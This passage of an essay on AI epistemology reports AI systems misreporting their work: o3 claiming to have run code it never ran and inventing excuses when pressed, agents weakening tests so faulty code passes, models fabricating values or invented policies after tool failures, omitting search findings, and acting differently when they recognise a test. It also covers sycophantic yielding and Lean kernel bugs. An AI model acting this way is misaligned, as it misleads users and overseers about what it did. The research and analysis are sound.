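*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two behaviours separately and found a similar trade-off. Four small models gave up 17.1 to 73.6 per cent of their correct answers, on average, when a user suggested a wrong one and asked if they were sure. They corrected 53.7 to 64.1 per cent of their wrong answers when a reference note contained the evidence they needed, but fewer when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

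Training the models not to yield often made them harder to correct. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of yielding by 32.9 points, but it also cut the model's rate of using a reference note by 53.7 points.

### Whether there was a belief to give up

A chatbot that drops "Wanjiru" as soon as someone objects may never have believed the answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a test for beliefs that doesn't rely on any single answer. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision, such as whether to take a bet.

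If a model has a belief about a patient, one number z, its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, should explain all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability p of "yes" follows

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × log(z/(1 − z)),

where a and b depend on the question and b is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The strongest models also came close to acting on their beliefs as instructed. A bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when z is above one third, and GPT-5.6 Terra's choices roughly followed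 such thresholds.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. Their conclusion rests on how well a model's answers fit together, not on whether they fit the evidence. A model that thought kidney disease was likely in anyone born on a Tuesday could pass their test if it did so consistently. Two models also reached different beliefs about the same case depending on how their reasoning happened to go. These differences accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities they stated, even though the evidence was the same each time.

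Yielding to a challenge does not show that a model lacks beliefs. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch found that people went along with a group's plainly wrong judgement about the length of a line about a third of the time, and we don't conclude from this that they had no beliefs about the lines. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the claims they tested were not core beliefs, the kind that people protect even when they cannot answer a challenge. GPT-5.1 resisted false passages far more often when it knew the answer, which would be hard to explain if it had no belief to give up. Even the planted belief about baking temperature usually survived an argument.

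A user's disagreement is evidence that justifies lowering confidence from 95 to 86 per cent, but it doesn't justify naming a new record holder or giving up 2 + 2 = 4 after a few turns of conversation. On a reasons-based account, an answer that changes because of a command or a childish tone doesn't rest on good reasons alone. On a reliabilist account, such a model may know the answer when a user asks neutrally, but its answers become less reliable when they depend on what the user already thinks.

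Firmness alone is no better. A chatbot that ignored every challenge would have been right about Wanjiru until August 2024, and wrong ever since.

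## When a model says it ran code that it never ran

A user who doubts an answer can also ask how the model got it. In April 2025 Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described conversations in which people asked this of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This version had no tool for running code. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave a number that it said it had generated and tested with a Python program. The number was not prime. When the user pressed it, o3 said it had miscopied the number from its terminal window and could not recover the original because it had closed the Python session.

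Chowdhury and colleagues collected more than a thousand conversations with o3, some by people and some by AI agents set up to investigate it. They then used Docent, a program in which a language model reads transcripts and picks out surprising behaviour. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own, outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's other reasoning models at the time, o1 and o3-mini, also made false claims about running code, more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. These counts don't show how often ordinary users met such claims, because the testers were looking for odd behaviour and the released o3 could run code in ChatGPT.

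Transluce offered several hypotheses. Pretraining text contains many programmers who report what they ran, and a model may imitate them, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. A model that had a code tool in training may also continue as if it had one when the tool is missing. Finally, OpenAI's reasoning models did not receive their earlier reasoning when the user sent a new message, so when o3 was asked how it had found the prime, it had its previous answer but no record of how it had reached it. This could explain why o3 defended the claim, but not why it first made it.

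### What happens in a real tool call

Suppose a chatbot has a code tool, and a user asks whether a 150-digit number is prime. The chatbot's instructions describe the tool and the format for using it. The model writes a request in that format, including a short program, and marks where the request ends. The software around the model, often called a harness, stops the model there and runs the program on an ordinary computer. The program prints "True" or "False". The harness adds this word to the model's input, marked as tool output, and runs the model again to finish the answer.

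The model never observes the program running. It receives a few tokens, and these are evidence because the number determined them. Such a program would typically use the Miller–Rabin test, which looks for signs that a number is not prime. A number that isn't prime passes one round of the test with a probability of at most 1/4, so the probability that it passes 20 independent rounds is at most

(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000009,

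or less than one in a trillion. If the model writes "True" itself, the word looks the same but depends only on what the model expected. Among odd numbers of about 150 digits, only one in 170 or so is prime, so a model that picks one without testing it will almost certainly be wrong.

Whether a tool runs can depend on the harness as well as the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) covers 13 mostly older models in a harness where the model was supposed to write an action, wait for the result and then answer. In 469 runs, a commercial model gave a wrong answer without any tool call. In 462 of these, it had written the action and the final answer together. The harness looked for a final answer first and ended the run when it found one, so the action never ran. The answer stated the result the model had predicted. A stricter harness would have stopped the model after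 the action. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs with this harness and in 93.5 per cent with the model's own standard interface for calling tools.

### Where the link can still break

A real result supports only the claim that the program tested. If the program only checks for divisors up to 1,000, "True" doesn't show that the user's number is prime. Software agents make a similar mistake when they change a test so that faulty code passes it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists cases of this among 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. An agent that has weakened a test can truthfully report that all the tests pass, but this is no longer evidence that the code works.

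Some bad requests, such as a command to edit a file that doesn't exist, are easier to catch because they conflict with the state of the computer. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a program that checks coding agents' requests against that state before they run. Its feedback led to the correction of 95 per cent of the invalid requests. This kind of check would still let through a valid program that answers the wrong question.

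The model can also misread the output. A program might print 0 to mean that it found no factors, and the model might take the 0 to mean "false".

Models can also make false claims after a tool fails. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) says that a crashed test runner "does not justify" the claim that the tests pass. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) wrote 1,024 tasks to measure what models report when a tool they have to call never returns a usable value. With instructions like those in a real product, they classed 14.1 per cent of responses as dishonest, meaning that the model either stated a value it had no basis for or declined and invented a reason, such as a company policy.

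Whether the models responded dishonestly depended on how the failure appeared. When the tool reported an error, none of the responses were dishonest. When it reported "ok" but the value was missing, out of date or corrupted, the rate of dishonest responses reached 45.3 per cent. The models seem to have responded to the label more than to the content. Sethi and colleagues also examined nine frameworks for building agents, none of which specified what a model should do when a tool fails. *Failure-Transparent Agents* warns that a model may claim success even after a visible failure, so clear error messages are not a complete remedy.

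Finally, a model can read a result correctly and still not report it. dave-engineer.pages.dev's *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) recounts a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a search tool whose results the user could not see, and planted fake results about Anthropic. In some cases the model left out what it had found, which the blog calls "lying by omission". Setting a result aside isn't always wrong. Someone whose living room thermometer shows 80°C should conclude that it is broken, but they should say that they are ignoring the reading and not report a temperature as if they had measured it.

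### Seeing and reading a dial

A tool result, like perception, brings in information that the model could not have worked out from its training, as when someone looks out of the window to see whether it is raining. But people can usually tell seeing from imagining. For a model, real and made-up tool results are both strings of tokens, distinguished only by the markers around them, and the model can write those markers too. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier Claude models often made up whole blocks of tool requests and results, as if a computer had run them.

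Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who tries to check a train's departure time by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture can't confirm the time if it comes from the same uncertain memory, and he compared this to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports are true. A model makes the same mistake when it becomes more confident after reading code output that it invented.

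Using a program's output is more like reading an instrument. To learn the temperature from a thermometer, one needs a working thermometer and has to read it correctly. Likewise, the program has to work and the model has to read its output correctly. But a manufacturer has tested the thermometer, while the model may have written the program a few seconds ago and not yet tested it. The model can do a brief test by running the program on numbers with known answers, such as 7 and 9, before using it on the user's number.

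### Whether the tool is part of the knower

If the interpreter tested the number, it isn't obvious that the model itself knows the number is prime. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto and Inga both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook, and both go there. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They stress that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the address down because he had once accepted it.

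A file of notes that a chatbot saves and rereads in every conversation comes fairly close to this. A code interpreter does not, because it holds no answer about the user's number until the program runs, so the system could not already have believed the answer. In the Transluce tests, o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running it, which is more like Otto leaving his notebook at home and insisting that he has just looked up the address.

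Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician's pencil helps with a proof but doesn't think. Defenders of Clark and Chalmers can reply that Otto's notebook is more than connected to him because it serves as his memory. This reply is much weaker for an interpreter, which a model uses for one calculation and may not use again. It seems better to treat the interpreter as an instrument that the model reads. If a model can know anything, it can then know that the number is prime, just as a person can know the temperature without the thermometer being part of their mind.

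### Whether the problem has shrunk

OpenAI confirmed that o3 sometimes made false claims about what it had done, and tried to correct this in GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training that gave the model partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. For three tests, the table gives the percentage of responses that misrepresented what the model had done or had access to.

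| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove | 47 | 17 |
| Web tools that did not work | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about an image that was missing | 87 | 9 |

The fall fits Transluce's suggestion that rewards were part of the cause, though the two models differ in many other ways. In conversations typical of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's for any kind of deception, including minor cases.

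Models released in 2026 have improved further. Claude Mythos Preview avoided making anything up 84.8 per cent of the time when a request needed a tool it didn't have, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Claude Opus 4.6, released only months earlier, did so 26 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that both are less likely than previous models to claim falsely that they have completed a task, but that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to state low-stakes falsehoods. So a model's honesty about its own work and its honesty in general don't always improve together.

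OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI also used both models to rerun more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. A monitor flagged 13.6 per cent of Astra's runs for low-severity misbehaviour, compared with 19.5 per cent of Sol's. Overstated success is a typical example, but the category is broad, so the share of runs with false reports must be lower.

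The companies ran most of these tests themselves, and newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. In the rerun of employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had influenced Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of audit conversations. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Still, the improvement is large and appears at both companies. OpenAI also found that Astra's advantage over Sol in avoiding serious misbehaviour stayed about the same when it excluded cases where either model had mentioned being tested. False reports have very probably become much rarer since o3, though they still occur.

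### Claims about one's own evidence

"This number is prime" is a claim about a number, and anyone with a computer can check it. "I ran a test and the number passed" is a claim about the speaker's evidence, and its main use is to help the listener decide how far to trust the first claim. If o3 had happened to pick a real prime, its claim to have run a test would still have been false. That false claim would also have done harm, because a user who knows that models are bad at guessing primes has reason to doubt the answer, and a report of a successful test removes that reason.

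A claim to have run code also differs from Haiku's false account of its addition because a model can often check the claim against its input. A tool result arrives there as text and remains at least until the harness removes earlier steps, whereas Haiku probably had no way to observe its own computation. The harness can also keep a log that lets other people verify whether the code ran.

Tools matter to a reliabilist because they can turn an answer that would almost certainly be wrong into one that is almost certainly right. The log also eases the generality problem, the difficulty of deciding which type of process to assess for reliability, because it records whether the answer came from a program or from memory. But users who see only the answer have to rely on the model's report of how it got the answer, which may be much less reliable than the program.

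On a reasons-based account, the printed "True" is a good candidate for the model's reason if a different output would have changed the model's answer. An invented "True" might also meet this condition, because the model may well base its answer on what it has just written. But it would be a bad reason, because it has no connection to the number.

If a model's output counts as assertion, the knowledge norm applies to "I ran a test" as a claim in its own right, as it does to a citation. After a failed call, the model can still properly assert that the tool returned nothing. Developers can train models to report their actions honestly, separately from training them to answer correctly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method in which a model answers, then reports whether it broke instructions or took shortcuts. Training rewards that report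 only for honesty. The confession is still a claim about the model's conduct, so users would need the log to check it.

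## What a machine-checked proof adds to a model's claim

When a chatbot runs a program to test whether a number is prime, the user gets a one-word result and has to trust the program. A machine-checked proof contains every step of an argument in a form that a separate program can verify, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to software called proof assistants. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

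The table goes through a very short proof from the encyclopedia entry *Lean (proof assistant)*. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

| Line of code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by` | States the theorem: for any statements p and q, if "p and q" is true, so is "q and p". |
| `intro h` | Assumes "p and q" and names this assumption h. It remains to prove "q and p". |
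| `apply And.intro` | Splits the task into two: prove q, then prove p. |
| `exact h.right` | Proves q, because q is the right-hand part of h. |
| `exact h.left` | Proves p, because p is the left-hand part of h. |

Lean treats a proof of "p and q" as a pair of proofs, one of p and one of q. The code above describes how to build a new pair in the opposite order. One part of Lean builds the pair, and a small program called the kernel then checks that it is what the theorem requires. If someone swapped the last two lines, the code would supply a proof of p where Lean needs a proof of q, and Lean would reject it.

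The same theorem also has a one-word proof, `grind`, which tells Lean to search for a proof automatically. The kernel checks the result the same way whether a person, a search program or a language model produced it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura explains that the rest of Lean is untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject a bad proof on its own.

Longer proofs build on theorems that Lean has already checked, and its main library contains nearly 300,000 of them. Writing formal proofs by hand is very slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of code.

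### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, notes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

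About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. This is weak evidence for checking, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and with 55 per cent of the manuscripts lacking code, the mistake had a better than even chance of turning up in one of those. The way Lean works is much stronger evidence. Its kernel would not accept a step that depends on the wrong sign, because that step doesn't follow from the previous one.

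On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, with a Lean proof. The conjecture is about how many edges one may have to follow to get between two corners of a shape with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. According to the original Hirsch conjecture, n − d edges are always enough for a shape with d dimensions and n faces. This is true of a cube, which has three dimensions and six faces and never requires more than 6 − 3 = 3 edges. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010. The polynomial version allowed more edges, as long as the number stayed below some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n²d. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is large enough.

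The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as he recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts explains the result and why it matters for optimisation. Huiberts had not looked at the proof, but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. Nobody could have confirmed the result by examining an example, because the smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to an AI system that Huiberts consulted.

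### Whether Lean proved the right theorem

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't tell whether this is the statement people have in mind. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

If someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ for all natural numbers x, y, z and n ≥ 3, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but never a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone excluded 0 but wrote n = 4 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a proof, but only of a case that Fermat himself had settled.

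For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar problem on a small website with 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

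An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In the formal classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. Xena reports never having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. It argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Lean accepted a proof of it. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false.

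A formal proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that most translations go wrong. A mismatch between the two proofs doesn't cast doubt on a theorem whose formal statement is correct, but it does mean that the Lean check doesn't verify the argument in the paper.

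### Whether the kernel can be wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which de Moura's team fixed within hours of receiving a report.

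An old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof. The Collatz proof used separate bugs in the two programs, so that one wrongly accepted what the other failed to inspect. A search for a proof that passes both checkers can find such combinations, so multiplying the checkers' error rates understates the risk. For example, if each checker let through one bad proof in a thousand, both would let through only one in a million if their errors were independent.

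Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) compares using independent checkers to towing a spare car everywhere, only for the spare to break down too. Its author knew of no case where such a checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

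Lean now comes with several additional kernels. Claude wrote a proof that one of them, con-leche, never accepts a contradiction, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Readers must therefore still trust a few small programs, but many people have tried to break them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

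### Tymoczko and Burge on computer proofs

In the 1970s philosophers were already arguing about whether to trust computer proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, far too many to check by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, which means going through all of it and seeing that it works. Nobody can do this with the four-colour proof. One essential step rests on a report of what a computer program produced, which is the same kind of evidence as the result of an experiment. Tymoczko accepted that we know the theorem, but concluded that our knowledge of it is partly empirical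 because it depends on observation as well as reasoning.

Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who begins to leave out proofs, saying that they are too long but that he has verified them. His colleagues trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, though we have better evidence that computers are reliable. OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean code do contain arguments, but a reader who accepts one without working through it is relying on something like "Simon says". Lean code removes the need to trust the model, but the reader still has to trust that the kernel ran correctly, so accepting the proof still rests partly on empirical evidence.

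Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that depending on a physical process doesn't make a justification empirical. Someone who works through a long proof depends on memory for the earlier steps, but memory only preserves the justification, and its reliability isn't one of the premises. Burge also held that we are entitled to accept an intelligible message that presents something as true, unless we have reason to doubt it, because intelligibility is a sign of a rational source. He extended this to computers, so a person could gain non-empirical knowledge of a theorem from a computer proof.

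Language models make the second part of this argument harder to accept. The manuscript with the sign error was presumably as intelligible as the others, and anyone who knows that models write fluent mistakes has a reason for doubt. A Lean check can remove that doubt, but after the Collatz bug people defended Lean by pointing to software versions, independent checkers and past failures, all empirical evidence. Burge could answer that this evidence only removes doubts and doesn't justify belief in the theorem. Tymoczko's view seems closer to how mathematicians now decide what to believe, but on either view they can know a theorem whose proof no person has worked through.

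### Who knows the theorem

People who take Fermat's Last Theorem on trust can rely on mathematicians who have studied the proof, but Huiberts may have had no such person for the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. If testimony can only pass on what someone already knows, then Huiberts either learned the result by testimony from the model or did not learn it by testimony. The second is more plausible, because a Lean certificate works more like an instrument reading. Other people can repeat the check, though not always easily. Xena's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

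For a reliabilist, Huiberts knows the result if accepting theorems on this basis rarely leads to error. The verdict again depends on how we describe the process. Believing a paper's main theorem because the paper comes with Lean code is risky, since about 13 per cent of the OpenAI theorems with code had code for something else. It is much safer to believe the theorem because an expert has also compared the formal statement with the paper's. The combination of model and kernel is likewise far more reliable than the model alone.

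On a reasons-based account, the model has a better claim to know the theorem than to know a birthday, because it has written down reasons that establish the conclusion. The kernel does not check whether those reasons are why the model accepts the conclusion. Like a thermometer, the kernel probably knows nothing. A mathematician who understands the statement and learns that the kernel accepted its proof has a good reason to believe it, and is the clearest example of someone who knows the theorem is true.

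That mathematician may still have no idea why it is true. In December 2026 OpenAI released two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about spheres. Only one had a Lean proof. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was especially excited about the one without a Lean proof, which uses a method Morrison helped develop, and invited people and their AIs to help formalise it. The second disproof would be superfluous if mathematicians cared only about truth, but they also want to know which ideas work. Gil Kalai says a colleague is planning a seminar to study the new results on optimisation.

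### Answering only with a certificate

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a similar standard for AI systems in areas such as health, law and politics. Under the "Brouwerian assertibility constraint", a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can supply a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and give the type of reason, such as weak evidence or a question outside its scope. The constraint is named after L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is neither true nor false until someone has proved or refuted it. Jülich applies this idea only to what a system is entitled to say, so a claim marked "Undetermined" may well be true.

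In one version, the system calculates a score for how well the public record supports a claim. It can't determine the score exactly, but it can certify that it lies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u. If τ is the score needed for an assertion, the system answers

Asserted if ℓ ≥ τ, Denied if u < τ, and Undetermined otherwise.

Jülich imagines a minister accused of corruption, with the threshold τ set at 0.7. Press reports give a range of 0.42 to 0.81, so the system answers "Undetermined", where a conventional chatbot might say that the minister was probably corrupt. After an official inquiry finds evidence of bribes, the range is 0.76 to 0.84 and the system may assert the claim.

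Jülich also proves that a system that always answers yes or no, and always has a sound certificate for its answer, is a procedure for deciding every question in its scope. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists for arithmetic. A system that covers arithmetic and answers yes or no only when it has a sound certificate must therefore sometimes answer "Undetermined".

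The constraint works well for proofs. Before 24 November, the right answer about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was "Undetermined", and afterwards "Denied", with the Lean code as the certificate. For the paper on Lech's conjecture, Lean code would justify the system in asserting the corollary but not the conjecture.

A medical claim is harder to verify. Suppose a nurse asks what energy to use for the first shock from a monophasic defibrillator, and the system finds only the page about biphasic devices. It should answer "Undetermined" and explain that the page covers a different device, rather than cite the page as support for 360 joules. If it finds the current guideline, it can attach the passage, its date and the patients it covers. But no kernel can check that the guideline is right or that it applies to this patient, and a score for how well the passage supports the claim is a model's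 estimate. Jülich acknowledges that strict bounds on the calculations of large language models are too wide to be useful, and allows statistical methods and retrieved documents instead.

The most serious objection concerns how strong certificates outside mathematics must be. If they have to be as strong as Lean proofs, the system will answer "Undetermined" to almost every medical question. If a cited document and an estimated score are enough, the certificate may be little better than an ordinary citation, which often fails to support the claim. Jülich can reply that even a weak certificate gives people something specific to challenge, and that a system which answers "Undetermined" can still show the nurse the relevant documents.

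Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a missing answer does. Suppose a system would get 950 of 1,000 medical questions right without the constraint. With it, the system answers 600, 594 of them correctly, and returns "Undetermined" for the other 400, of which it would have got 356 right and 44 wrong. The constraint prevents 44 wrong answers but leaves 400 questions unanswered, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about nine times as much harm as a missing one. That may be true when a patient can ask a doctor the next day, but it is much less likely during a cardiac arrest.

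## Which norm of assertion models follow

Nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which suggests that a speaker must meet some condition to assert something properly. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942, and the puzzle they raise is called Moore's paradox.

The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it" does not contradict itself, because it often rains without a given person believing it. The same facts sound fine in the past tense ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it") or from another speaker ("It is raining, but you don't believe it"). The trouble therefore seems to lie in asserting the sentence about oneself, in the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore explained this by saying that people who assert something imply that they believe it. The first half of the sentence then implies a belief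 that the second half denies. The clash disappears when someone only reads the sentence aloud, because the reader isn't telling anyone about the weather.

### Knowledge, good reasons or belief

Moore's sentence suggests that speakers must at least believe what they assert. Williamson, who proposed the knowledge norm, points out that "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds just as odd. If p is "it is raining" and K means "the speaker knows that", the knowledge norm allows this assertion only if

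K(p ∧ ¬Kp).

To know "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining", a speaker would have to know both halves. Only truths can be known, so knowing the second half means that the speaker does not know it is raining. This contradicts knowing the first half. Williamson also observes that it seems wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" merely because the lottery was large, however long the odds.

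Jennifer Lackey argues that speakers may assert what it is reasonable for them to believe, provided they assert it because it is reasonable. Her main evidence is the example of Stella, a creationist teacher who neither believes nor knows that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* but is right to teach it.

The philosopher Kent Bach, quoted in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argues for a belief norm. He reasons that asserting something sincerely means believing it, so belief is the only rule specific to assertion.

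The three norms disagree about the cases in the table, which shows whether each norm permits the assertion.

| Assertion | Knowledge | Good reasons | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a cat at home", when thieves have just taken the cat without the owner's knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stella's statement about *Homo erectus* | No | Yes | No |
| "This horse will win", on a hunch | No | No | Yes |

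The cat example counts against the knowledge norm, since the owner seems to have said nothing improper. Williamson replies that the owner broke the rule but acted reasonably. The hunch example counts against the belief norm, though defenders of that norm can say that the fault lies in the belief and not in asserting it.

A norm that requires only good reasons for a claim would permit some attempts to deceive. For example, a seller might wrongly believe that a car is dangerous, despite excellent test results, and try to trick a buyer by saying it is safe. The test results are good reasons for the claim. Lackey's version of the norm excludes this case because the seller's claim isn't based on those results.

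### Whether assertion is weak

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) argue that people properly assert things on far less evidence than most of these philosophers allow. In one of their examples, Liam thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that John will bring Indian food for dinner. When asked what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", and nobody would object. In another, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. If someone asks who will win, "It'll be Claire" is a natural answer, although it has only a 25 per cent chance of being true.

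Small doubts can also add up. If 98 guests have accepted an invitation and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of coming, the probability that all of them come is

0.99⁹⁸ ≈ 37 per cent.

The host can still answer "Ninety-eight" when someone asks how many guests there will be.

Mandelkern and Dorst also answer the argument from Moore's paradox. A game show contestant who admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began may still guess "The war started in 1760" when the host insists. But the contestant can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know that it did". Each half was acceptable on its own, so a ban on asserting what one doesn't know cannot explain why the combination is odd. They tentatively suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, even when everyone knows they aren't.

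One objection is that these are guesses and predictions, not assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that their opponents need a way to tell the two apart without assuming that assertion requires strong evidence. They also accept that some settings, such as a courtroom, require stronger evidence than others. This matters for chatbots because the same system may answer a pub quiz question and a question about a drug dose in the same tone, though a 55 per cent chance of being right might justify the quiz answer but hardly the answer about the dose.

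### Twelve models and a speaker called Robin

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) reported the first test of Moore's paradox on language models in *Assertion and Belief*. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without reasoning before the answer. They used 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed".

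The researchers told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made a statement, and asked whether it made sense. Robin stated a proposition and then added "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but it isn't" (a contradiction), or "but that's okay" (a harmless addition). Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often, and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentences generally did not make the models accept them more, so the models had not just memorised a string of words.

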